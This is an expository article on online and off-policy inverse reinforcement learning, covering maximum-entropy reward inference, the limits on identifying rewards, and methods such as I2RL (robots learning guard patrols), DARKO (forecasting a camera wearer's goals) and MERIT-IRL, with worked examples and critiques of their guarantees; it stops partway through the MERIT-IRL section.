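# Online and off-policy inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards from ongoing behaviour and from data produced by other policies

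## Inverse reinforcement learning, and what online and off-policy mean in it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. IRL is useful when people can perform a task, or watch others perform it, but can't write down its reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward when the task is judged from camera images. Driving needs a far more complex reward, but car makers can cheaply collect large amounts of data on how their customers drive.

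Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of recovering rewards from behaviour to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of its cost function. Economists worked on versions of the problem in the 1970s. An early landmark in machine learning is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which described the whole set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. That set is large, which has been a problem for the field ever since. Some rewards in it, such as a reward of zero everywhere, fit any behaviour and so are no use even for copying the agent. Others single out the observed behaviour in the agent's current setting, but predicting what the agent will do when its circumstances change requires knowing which reward is the real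 one.

In the textbook version of inverse reinforcement learning, a learner receives a complete batch of demonstrations, guesses a reward, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, compares this behaviour with the demonstrations and revises the guess. It has to work out the behaviour again after every revision. Online methods revise the reward while demonstrations are still arriving. Off-policy methods use data that the policy currently being trained did not produce. Both terms have several meanings in the literature, which are much easier to distinguish by reference to the standard update.

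### States, policies and values

The usual model of an agent acting over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

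Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or move to the other at each step, the rooms are A and B, and γ = 0.9. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and the Q-function Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent begins with action a. Each step in B gives a reward of 1, and each step in A gives 0. An agent that stays in B forever receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, so V(B) = 10. An agent in A that moves immediately receives nothing for the first step and is then in B, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A for one step before moving discounts this by another factor of 0.9, so Q(A, stay) = 8.1.

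IRL removes the reward from this list and tries to recover it from behaviour. Say an observer watches an expert who moves with probability 0.9 when in A and stays with probability 0.9 when in B. The expert seems to like B, but the observer still has to work out how much, and whether the expert likes B itself or something about the act of moving.

### The maximum-entropy model

An agent that strictly maximises its reward has no reason to pick the worse action one time in ten. Taken literally, strict optimality would make a single slip rule out every reward except the uninformative ones. The maximum-entropy model softens it: better actions are exponentially more likely, rather than certain. In symbols,

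π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

where s' is the next state and E averages over the dynamics. The V in these equations is a "soft" value. It replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows is never more than the log of the number of actions above the true maximum. Each extra unit of Q multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7, so the nine-to-one odds in the two rooms correspond to a gap of log 9, or about 2.2 units. Some versions divide Q and V by a temperature before exponentiating. A high temperature flattens the choices, a temperature near zero brings back the strict maximiser, and the equations above have a temperature of 1.

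Two different models of the agent lead to these equations. In one, the agent earns its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, measured by entropy. In the other, which economists call dynamic discrete choice, the agent maximises strictly, but each action also has a random payoff that only the agent sees. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models yield the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

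Another justification makes no claim about the agent's psychology. Suppose the reward is linear, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ lists features such as "in room B" and θ lists their weights. If a learner's policy accumulates the same expected discounted features as the expert, it earns the same return as the expert under the true weights, whatever those are. Many policies and many weights meet this condition. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the learner chooses the most random of the matching policies, on the grounds that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match in this optimisation. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies this form of the principle to models of very large populations, with long-run averages in place of discounted sums.

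The entropy has to be "causal", meaning it measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent could know at the time. Brian Ziebart's original 2008 formulation instead weighted each whole trajectory in proportion to the exponential of its total reward. This works when actions have certain outcomes, but Gleave and Toyer show how it can fail when they don't. In their example, an agent can take a sure two-step route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 the other half. The trajectory weighting treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of log 2, about 0.7. With a small enough discount factor, the model then predicts that the agent will gamble, even though the safe route always has the higher expected return. Ziebart's later version, which uses causal entropy, fixes this.

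### The gradient and its two halves

To fit a reward r_θ with adjustable parameters θ, the learner can maximise the probability that the model gives to the expert's recorded actions. The log-probability of each action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals r_θ(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). Along a trajectory, with discounting, the value of every later state enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything cancels except the value of the starting state s₀:

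log-likelihood = (expert's average discounted reward under r_θ) − V_θ(s₀) + constant

Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation is exact only if the recorded transitions follow the true dynamics, and a small sample follows them only roughly. This should affect online methods most, since their early updates use very little data.

The slope of V_θ(s₀) with respect to θ turns out to be the discounted reward gradient that an agent following the implied policy π_θ would accumulate. So the gradient of the likelihood is

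E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π_θ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)]

For a linear reward, ∇r_θ is the feature vector, and the gradient is the expert's average features minus those of the policy that the current reward implies. We call these two parts of the gradient the expert term and the policy term.

In this example, the two-room world has a single feature, which is 1 in B and 0 in A, and every trajectory starts in A. From either room, the expert is in B at the next step with probability 0.9, so the expert term is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8.1. At θ = 0, the implied policy chooses each room with probability 0.5 and the policy term is 4.5. The gradient is therefore 3.6, so θ should increase. At θ = 1, the implied policy chooses B with probability 0.71, the policy term is 6.4 and the gradient is 1.7. The gradient reaches zero at θ = 2.44, where the implied policy matches the expert.

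The expert term is easy to compute because it is an average over recordings and needs no model of the world. The policy term takes more computation. In a small world with known dynamics, the learner can solve the soft equations again for each θ. On a robot, or in any large simulator, it would have to train a policy to convergence and run it after every adjustment of the reward, which Gleave and Toyer describe as extremely demanding computationally. Online methods, in the most common sense of the term, change how the data for the expert term arrive, while off-policy methods mostly change where the samples for the policy term come from.

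### What "online" can mean

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "online" for settings where observations accumulate and rerunning everything on the full record is impractical. When the reward is linear and the behaviour is fully visible, the expert's side of the computation is easy to update. The learner keeps a running average of the expert's features and a count of the trajectories in it. If the average covers 30 trajectories and 10 more arrive, the new average is three quarters of the old one plus one quarter of the average over the new 10, and the learner can discard the recordings. This doesn't work with a neural-network reward, because ∇r_θ changes whenever θ does, so a stored average becomes out of date.

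The amount of new data used for each update varies widely. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, update the reward whenever a new observation of the agent becomes available. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, update it at each new state-action pair of a single trajectory that is still in progress. In all these cases the learner only observes the data as it arrives.

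Theorists often use "online" in a different sense. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, call a setting online when the learner acts in the environment and can query the expert as it goes. At each step the learner chooses an action and receives feedback, which is either a sample of what the expert would do in that state or a yes-or-no answer on whether the expert would ever take the learner's action. In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed dataset and no further interaction.

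The two senses are nearly independent. A robot that watches a patrol from a hiding place is online in the streaming sense, though it never acts in the patrol's environment or queries the guards. The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues propose for their online setting explores first, then collects a dataset, and then estimates the rewards from the whole dataset at once, so it does not update them as data arrives.

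Interacting with the environment helps a learner in a way that receiving data as a stream doesn't. In the offline guarantee of Zhao and colleagues, the number of recorded episodes the learner needs grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which is large when the dataset seldom visits the states and actions that matter for the policy under evaluation. In their online guarantee, the number of available actions replaces this coefficient because the learner can visit neglected states itself. A learner that only watches the expert can't do this, so its data covers only what the expert happens to do.

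### What "off-policy" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a method is off-policy if it evaluates or trains one policy with samples from another. This can happen in at least three places in IRL.

The most common source of off-policy data is the learner's own past. Each time the reward changes, the implied policy changes too, so transitions gathered earlier no longer reflect the learner's current behaviour and are, strictly, the wrong samples for the policy term. Discarding them is wasteful when each one took time to collect on a physical machine. Off-policy methods therefore keep them in a store called a replay buffer. They either correct for the mismatch with importance weights, which reweight samples from one distribution to represent another, or leave it uncorrected on the grounds that it is tolerable.

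The data may instead come from a third party. In the offline setting of Zhao and colleagues, a behaviour policy, which need not be the expert's, visits states in the environment, and the expert labels those states with its own choices. Kang's lecture note, by contrast, assumes a fixed dataset that comes entirely from a single expert. Both settings are offline, and the learner's policy produces none of the data in either, but their coverage differs. An expert's own log has many samples along the expert's usual routes and very few elsewhere, while another policy's log may cover a wider range of states with few samples of each. Without interaction, the policy term has to come from a learned model of the dynamics or from a reformulation that avoids fresh samples.

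Finally, the demonstrator's policy may change, for example when a person is still learning the task and improves over time. The expert term in the gradient then averages over several policies, and a method that assumes a single fixed expert will fit a reward to that mixture rather than to any policy the person followed. This problem affects the expert term, whereas the other two complications mainly affect the policy term, and the usual corrections for old learner samples do not fix it.

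These senses can occur in any combination. For example, a robot that receives demonstrations one at a time while it trains from a replay buffer is online on the expert's side and off-policy on the learner's side.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

All of this concerns how to estimate the two terms. A separate question is whether perfect estimates would settle the reward, and for a single expert in a single environment they don't. Substituting the equation for Q into the one for π and rearranging gives, at temperature 1,

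r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

An observer who watches for long enough learns π and the dynamics, but V never appears in the data. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V, the formula returns a reward whose value function is V and whose optimal policy is the observed one. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n unknowns remain undetermined, one per state.

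The term V(s) − γE[V(s')] is an example of potential shaping, which adds to a reward some function of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the same function at the next state. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. For a maximum-entropy expert, any two rewards that explain the same behaviour also differ only by a shaping term. Kang attributes the proof of this to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and Cao and colleagues give the corresponding result in reinforcement learning terms.

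An observer learns even less about the reward from a strictly optimal expert. Ng and Russell's older formula, as Zhao and colleagues restate it for tasks of fixed length, replaces log π(a|s) with zero for any action the expert takes and with a penalty for any action the expert avoids. The data do not constrain the size of these penalties. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal, and doubling all the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Under the maximum-entropy model, by contrast, zero reward implies uniformly random behaviour, which the data can rule out, and doubling the rewards makes the expert favour the better actions more strongly. The data can therefore fix the scale of the reward, but only if the observer already knows the temperature.

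In the two rooms, n = 2, so V(A) and V(B) are free. Adding the same constant to both shifts every reward by one tenth of that constant without changing behaviour, so only the difference between them matters. Setting V to zero gives rewards of −0.105 for the expert's preferred actions (moving from A, staying in B) and −2.303 for the others. Setting V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10 instead gives leaving B the highest reward of any action. The table lists these two choices of V and three others that follow from conventions researchers might adopt. The last two columns give the probability of the preferred action, which is the same in both rooms, first in the original world and then in one where attempts to move fail half the time.

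| Choice of V | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move | Moves always work | Moves fail half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 0 in both rooms | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.303 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| V(A) = 0, V(B) = 10 | −9.105 | −2.303 | 0.895 | 7.697 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reward depends on the room only | −2.303 | −2.303 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Staying pays exactly 0 | 21.972 | 0 | 0 | −21.972 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
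| Moving pays exactly 0 | 0 | −1.156 | 1.156 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

All five rewards reproduce the expert perfectly in the original world, but their predictions differ once the doors start to stick. The V(B) = 10 case can be checked by hand. Let d be the new gap between the soft values of B and A. The soft equations reduce to d = 10 + 0.45d, so d is 18.18. The preferred action's advantage in Q is then −6.803 + 0.45 × 18.18, or 1.38, which gives odds of about four to one and a probability of 0.80. With V(B) = 30, the probability falls further, to 0.44, and the agent is predicted to stay out of B most of the time.

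This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which holds for every possible dynamics, because the theorem concerns a term that depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The rewards in the table depend only on the state and the action, so their values incorporate the old dynamics. In the V(B) = 10 row, an agent in A receives a penalty of 9.105 for trying to move, whether or not the door opens. If the reward had subtracted the extra 9 only on arrival in B, and the reward for leaving B had been adjusted in the same way, the probability would have stayed at 0.90. When an observer records the reward as r(s,a), as most methods do, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics change.

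The V = 0 row is also unaffected, but only because it describes an agent that places no value on where it will end up, so no change to the dynamics can alter its choices. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods, those that weight whole trajectories by exponentiated reward, implicitly assume such a myopic agent. That claim seems too broad for deterministic environments. Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that the value terms cancel along the trajectory in these environments, so the same weighting also describes a far-sighted agent.

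The other rows remove the ambiguity by assumption. One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the room, as the one-feature gradient did earlier when it found that B is worth 2.44 more than A per step. In this example that restriction determines the reward up to a constant, but whether it does so in general depends on the dynamics. Econometricians more often assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, typically zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is right for describing behaviour in the original environment. For forecasting, however, it is a substantive claim about the agent. Setting the reward for staying to zero gives a prediction of 0.98 once moves start to fail, while setting the reward for moving to zero gives 0.89, and both fit the recordings equally well. More recent statistical work accepts the ambiguity and studies how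 well a learner can estimate one conventional member of the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves finite-sample guarantees for a least-squares representative.

A longer stream of demonstrations or better reuse of old samples improves the estimates of π and the dynamics but does not constrain V any further. Cao and colleagues prove that observing agents with the same reward under a different discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics can determine V up to a constant.

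## Updating the reward session by session: patrolling robots and a wearable camera

The earliest online IRL methods revise the reward after every observed action. Arora and colleagues describe a 2010 method by Jin and colleagues in which the learner starts with the same reward in every state. The learner predicts the expert's best action under its current reward, then observes what the expert does. It changes the reward only if the prediction was wrong, by a small step scaled by the difference in expected value between the observed action and the predicted one.

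Li and Burdick replaced this correction with a gradient step that makes the observed action more probable. The obstacle is that the Q-function of an optimal agent contains a maximum over next actions, and a maximum has no derivative where two actions tie. Their method, Bellman gradient iteration, swaps the maximum for a smooth approximation, such as the log of a sum of exponentials from the soft equations. Differentiating the smoothed equations gives a second pair with the same structure:

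∇Q(s,a) = E[∇r(s') + γ∇V(s')]

∇V(s) = Σₐ w(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters θ. The reward depends on the state the agent reaches, and the weights w(a|s) favour the better actions. The learner solves for the gradients by repeated substitution, as it does for the values, and then updates θ. It stores only θ and the latest observation.

This saves memory but not much planning, because the learner must solve both sets of equations again after every action. In the experiments it did so for 30 copies of θ with different random starting points, to guard against local optima. Li and Burdick tested it on one grid with a single rewarding corner and another whose rewards depended on nearby coloured objects. The correlation between the learned and true rewards rose over a stream of 150,000 state-action pairs, or about 1,500 per cell of a 10 × 10 grid. A robot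 that has to slip past a guard may see only a hundred actions, so it needs to learn more from each one than a single small update allows.

### Sessions and when to stop them

Arora and colleagues proposed a formal framework for online IRL called incremental IRL, or I2RL, which divides learning into sessions. Each session takes the expert's decision process without the reward, the behaviour observed since the last session and the previous reward estimate, and returns a revised estimate. The learner can iterate within a session until the estimate settles. A session can contain any amount of behaviour, so Jin's method, which uses one action per session, also counts as I2RL.

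Sessions can continue forever, or the learner can stop by one of two rules. Under the first rule, the learner stops when the log-likelihood of the demonstrations so far changes by less than a small threshold from one session to the next. Under the second, it stops when a session reduces the inverse learning error by less than the threshold. This error is the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's policy in the expert's world. Computing it requires the expert's true policy, so the second rule is only useful for testing methods in simulation.

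The likelihood rule can trigger too early because the likelihood may stall for a session or two by chance. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, suggests checking how much the likelihood varies over a moving window of sessions instead. Both rules detect that learning has stopped making progress, but the learned reward may still be wrong.

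The likelihood rule doesn't require the learner to keep old recordings. With a linear reward and full visibility, the learner can compute the likelihood from the running average described earlier.

### Filling in the steps the robot can't see

In the application behind I2RL, a robot watches guards from a fixed spot, and walls hide most of their route. Arora and colleagues call this occlusion, meaning that the robot sees some states perfectly and others not at all. If the robot averaged features over only the visible steps, its estimate would treat anything the guards do only out of sight as if it never happened.

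Their method, incremental latent maximum entropy, treats the missing steps as hidden variables and uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing data and refitting the model. Suppose a guard walks out of view at the end of a hallway and reappears a few steps later, facing the other way. The guard may have turned around immediately and paused, or gone on into a side hallway and turned there. In the expectation step, the learner uses its current reward to work out how likely each way of filling the gap is. If the side hallway has a 70% probability, this trajectory adds 0.7 (before discounting) to the count for the feature "turned around in the side hallway". There are usually too many possibilities to list, so the learner samples them.

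In the maximisation step, the learner treats these expected counts as if it had observed them, and adjusts the reward weights until the policy they imply produces the same expected features. The new weights change the probabilities of the completions, so the learner repeats both steps until the weights converge. Each update multiplies every weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights to sum to one, which fixes the scale of the reward by convention. The update also keeps every weight positive, so the method can represent a guard's dislike of a feature only if someone also defines the opposite feature.

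A learner that fills gaps in its data using its current estimates can settle on a wrong answer. The batch version of the method, which Bogert and colleagues introduced in 2016, addresses this by running from several random starting points and keeping the solution with the highest entropy. The incremental version starts each session from the previous weights.

Occlusion also makes the running average less exact, because the average then includes estimates of hidden steps, computed with the weights at the time. A batch method recomputes all of these estimates whenever the weights change. The incremental method never revises them, so in session 20 the first trajectory still counts for a twentieth of the average, with its gaps filled in using an almost untrained reward. This may be why the incremental method did slightly worse than the batch method on small amounts of data in the experiments.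 It is also a large part of why the incremental method is faster, since each session only has to sample completions for the new trajectory.

### How much data the guarantee requires

Arora and colleagues prove a confidence bound for the case where the robot sees everything. Let K be the number of features, with true weights between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of trajectories so far. Then the log-likelihood under the learned reward falls short of that under the true reward by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

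δ = 2K exp(−nε²(1 − γ)² / 2K²)

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to differ from its expected value. Each discounted feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If all K averages are close to their expected values, the two likelihoods are also close.

The patrol problem has K = 6 and γ = 0.99. Keeping the shortfall to at most ε = 1 with 90% confidence requires n ≈ 3.4 million trajectories. The main reason n is so large is the factor (1 − γ)², which raises the requirement 10,000-fold.

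*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) gives numbers that look far more practical. It restates the bound in terms of a tolerance τ on each feature average, extends it to occlusion by adding a tolerance of 0.05 for the sampled completions, and calculates how many trajectories give 80% confidence. The last column below, which follows from the same theorem, shows how large a shortfall in log-likelihood the guarantee still allows.

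| Feature tolerance τ | Trajectories required | Shortfall the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 957 | 120 |
| 0.04 | 1,496 | 108 |

These shortfalls are too large for the guarantee to be useful. The algebra works if the log-likelihood is an average per trajectory, and the trajectories in the experiments had five steps, with four possible actions at each. A learner that ignored the data and gave every action a probability of one quarter would have a log-likelihood of −5 log 4, or about −6.9, per trajectory. No reward can do better than 0, so this learner is never more than 6.9 behind, and a guarantee of being within 180 adds nothing. Replacing the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 100 with the actual trajectory length of five lowers the guarantee to about 9, which is still more than 6.9.

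The theorem also assumes independent trajectories. Arora and colleagues note that this holds when each session starts from the same state, but five-step pieces of a continuous patrol start wherever the last piece ended. At τ = 0.1, the formula gives zero confidence until about the 125th trajectory, while the main accuracy plots stop at 25. The method did converge within the 239 sessions given in the table for that tolerance. Because the bound is so loose, the evidence for I2RL has to come from the experiments.

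### Getting past the guards

The main experiment simulates two guards patrolling the hallways of a building at the University of Georgia. The robot has to reach a goal cell without either guard seeing it, and each guard can see three cells ahead. A guard's state is its position and orientation, which gives 124 states, and the guard can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The robot knows these dynamics but not where the guards turn around.

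One of the six features records whether an action takes the guard to a new cell, and the other five each record turning around in one of five regions. The true weights are 0.57 for moving, 0.43 for turning around in one of the regions and zero for the rest, which makes the guards walk back and forth indefinitely. After learning a reward for each guard, the robot computes their policies, predicts where they will be and solves its own planning problem. An error in the reward affects the robot's plan only if it leads to a wrong prediction of the patrol.

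Arora and colleagues ran 100 trials for each data point, gave both methods the same data, and used one trajectory per session. As the data grew, the two methods learned the guards' behaviour about equally well, measured by both the share of states where they predicted the action correctly and the inverse learning error. The incremental method was faster, and its speedup rose to a factor of four. A variant that kept the running average but started each session from random weights was slower, so part of the speedup comes from reusing the previous session's weights.

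The methods differed more in how often the robot reached the goal unseen. With a full view of the patrol, the incremental robot succeeded in about 65% of runs, while the batch robot did not exceed 40% at any level of visibility. Each run timed out after the average time for watching, learning and two rounds of the patrol, which was 1,650 seconds when the robot could see 30% of the patrol and 110 seconds when it could see everything.

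At low visibility, more than half of the batch runs timed out, so they failed however good their answers were. Arora puts the incremental method's timeout rate below 4% at every level of visibility. With a full view, timeouts explain much less of the difference in success rates. Only 10% of batch runs timed out, and if the other 90% had succeeded as often as the incremental runs that finished, the batch robot would have succeeded about 60% of the time overall. That leaves about 20 points of the 25-point gap unexplained. Arora and colleagues say only that other factors play secondary roles, which seems an understatement in this condition. Better inference by the incremental method is an unlikely explanation, because the two methods were similarly accurate. A batch run that finishes just before the deadline may have fewer chances left to move, but Arora and colleagues don't test this.

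The results on physical robots fit the timeout explanation better. On TurtleBots in the real hallway, with less than 30% of the patrol visible and 50 trials per point, the incremental method's success rate approached 40% and stayed above the batch method's. In a larger space, where the robot saw 18% of the patrol, Arora reports that the incremental method's success rate reached 35% after about 22 trajectories, or 110 state-action pairs. This was 10 points higher than the batch method's. The batch method's timeout rate passed 40%, while the incremental method's stayed below 10%. With few trajectories, the two methods predicted the guards' actions about equally well, but only the incremental method's success rate was rising. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) presents the simulated and physical patrols together.

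They also compared I2RL with an online version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to imitate the expert without producing a usable reward. GAIL predicted at most 52% of the guards' actions, even with a full view. Under occlusion, it also needed many more trajectories than I2RL to recover its own full-view performance. GAIL may just be poorly suited to this problem, so the comparison is weak evidence about imitation in general.

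Arora's later work still learns the reward session by session but handles different problems with the data. One extension separates demonstrations that follow different rewards, such as those of a worker who sometimes inspects onions one at a time and sometimes rolls a hand over many at once. Another learns the reward while estimating how often the robot's camera gives wrong readings.

### Forecasting where a camera wearer will go

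Two years before I2RL, *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) introduced DARKO, a system that predicts where a person wearing a camera is heading and updates after each completed activity. DARKO starts without states, goals or a map, whereas I2RL assumes that the learner knows everything about the expert's world except the reward.

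As video arrives, DARKO tracks the wearer's position and detects when they pick up or put down an object. A state combines the wearer's 3D position, the objects in hand and the type of room where the wearer last stopped. DARKO adds each new state to its list of states and each observed transition to a table that serves as the dynamics. When the wearer stops moving, DARKO records the place as a goal and ends the episode. It then updates the reward, which is linear in the position coordinates, the last room type, the held objects and the act of picking up or releasing each object.

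The update is a single step along the usual gradient. DARKO computes the policy term on the map so far and takes the expert term from the episode that has just ended. It then shrinks the weights if their length exceeds a limit B. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two terms, so implementing it literally would move the reward in the wrong direction.) DARKO keeps no running average and retains nothing of the demonstrations themselves except the weights, so it uses each episode's expert term in only one update.

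To forecast a goal g, DARKO uses the progress the person has made towards it:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) exp(V_g(current state) − V_g(starting state))

V_g is the soft value of a state when g is the destination. Suppose that since the person set off, the value for the kitchen has risen from −4 to −1 and the value for the bedroom from −4 to −3. With equal priors, the kitchen is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the bedroom, which gives it a probability of 88%. Picking up an object can also change the prediction. In one example from the dataset, DARKO assigned the bedroom and the kitchen about equal probability until the wearer picked up a mug, and then assigned the kitchen a much higher one.

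Rhinehart and Kitani's dataset covers two homes, two offices and a laboratory, and includes about 200 trajectories, 19 objects and 17 types of place. They describe it as over 15 days of recording, but each "day" was a scripted sequence that the wearers helped to write. The trajectories average 21.4 seconds, so the whole dataset contains little more than an hour of movement towards goals.

They compared DARKO with a logistic regression, a recurrent neural network and a method for early event detection, all updated after every episode. The table gives the mean probability that each system assigned to the true goal, first with automatic detection of stops and objects and then with hand-made labels.

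| Environment | DARKO, detectors | Best rival, detectors | DARKO, labels | Best rival, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.524 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.648 |
| Home 2 | 0.378 | 0.299 | 0.683 | 0.563 |
| Office 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Office 2 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| Lab 1 | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.880 | 0.774 |

DARKO scored highest in all five environments, though by only about 0.01 in the second office. Clean input made a bigger difference than the choice of method. In four of the five environments, the best competing method with hand-made labels beat DARKO with automatic detection. The action detector was right 56% to 71% of the time. DARKO also can't forecast a goal until the person has stopped there once.

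The same model predicts how long a trip will take. Its median error in the laboratory was 6.3%, compared with 35.4% for a method that looked up the most similar past trajectory, but the lookup method was slightly better in the two homes.

### Regret and the true reward

Arora and colleagues argue that their confidence bound also covers DARKO if the number of stored past trajectories is set to zero. But n is then 1, and the formula gives no confidence. A learner that takes one step per episode and moves on needs another kind of guarantee, and Rhinehart and Kitani base theirs on regret.

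The loss for an episode is the average of −log π(a|s) over the wearer's actions, so it is small when the model gave high probabilities to what the person did. Regret after t episodes is the learner's total loss, with the weights it held at the time of each episode, minus the total loss of the best single set of weights chosen in hindsight. In the two-room world from earlier, the expert takes the preferred action with probability 0.9, so the best possible model has a loss of 0.325 per step. A learner that starts with a reward of zero gives each action probability 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 per step, so its regret grows by 0.368 per step until it improves.

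For DARKO with d features, Rhinehart and Kitani prove that

regret after t episodes ≤ 2B√(2td)

The proof starts from the standard result that online gradient descent with step size λ has regret of at most B²/(2λ) plus λ times the sum of the squared gradient lengths. With features between 0 and 1, each squared length is at most 4d, so the bound becomes B²/(2λ) + 4λtd. Setting λ = B/(2√(2td)), which requires knowing t in advance, makes the two terms equal and gives the result.

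Total regret grows at most with the square root of t, so average regret per episode falls towards zero. Learning theorists call such an algorithm "no-regret". The first home has 37 features: three coordinates, seven room types, nine objects and eighteen actions. If B is 1, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after 29,600 episodes, and the dataset has about 40 per environment. The measured average regret still approached zero in all five environments, so the algorithm did much better than the worst case, as I2RL did.

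Low regret means that the learner predicts almost as well as the best fixed reward it could have chosen. How good that is depends on the features. If the learner in the two-room world has a single feature that equals 1 in both rooms, every weight implies the same 50–50 behaviour, so regret is exactly zero from the first episode even though the learner has learned nothing. DARKO's reward is linear in the position coordinates, so position alone can make the reward rise steadily across a building but can't single out a room in the middle. The best fixed weights have the same limitation, so it doesn't add to the regret.

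Even when the features are rich enough and the predictions are perfect, regret can't identify the reward, because it depends only on action probabilities, and rewards that differ by potential shaping give the same probabilities. The five rewards in the earlier table all have a loss of 0.325 per step and zero regret while the doors work, but they lead to different predictions once the doors stick. Regret also counts only the states that the person visits, so a reward that is badly wrong about the garage may add no regret until the person goes in there.

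Arora proves a no-regret result for I2RL as well, for fully visible experts. It requires the learner to match the expert's features within a tolerance that shrinks over sessions, for instance in proportion to 1/i in session i, and Arora concedes that the optimiser may get stuck before reaching that tolerance. With this schedule, the stated confidence also collapses unless the number of trajectories grows faster than the square of the number of sessions, but the patrol experiments added only one trajectory per session. A tolerance that shrank more slowly would be easier to meet, but the same limits on inferring the reward from regret would apply.

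Nobody can check DARKO's reward directly, since the camera wearer's true reward is unknown. Li and Burdick set the true rewards in simulation, so they could measure how well their learned rewards correlated with them. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change this correlation. They also assumed that the reward depends only on the state, which, before learning begins, excludes many of the alternative rewards that shaping could produce.

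## Updating the reward at every step of one unfinished trajectory

DARKO updates its forecast while a person is still walking, but it updates the reward only after the person stops. That is too late for an observer who must learn from a single trajectory and act before it ends. Liu and Zhu's examples are rescuers who need to know where a gunman is heading and a broker who infers a customer's taste for risk from daily trades. Their method, MERIT-IRL (meta-regularised in-trajectory IRL), updates both a reward and a policy after every state-action pair.

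Liu and Zhu call MERIT-IRL the first in-trajectory framework, which seems too strong, since Li and Burdick's method also updates its reward estimate after every action. Unlike that method, MERIT-IRL takes only one planning step per observation, reuses the whole trajectory so far and starts from a reward learned on related tasks.

### One policy step and one reward step

The loss for the pair observed at time t is

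Lₜ(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term of the loss is small when the reward makes the observed action likely. The second term penalises distance from θ̄, the parameters learned on related tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because π_θ is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward r_θ, computing the loss exactly requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for every θ. Minimising the loss is therefore a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another.

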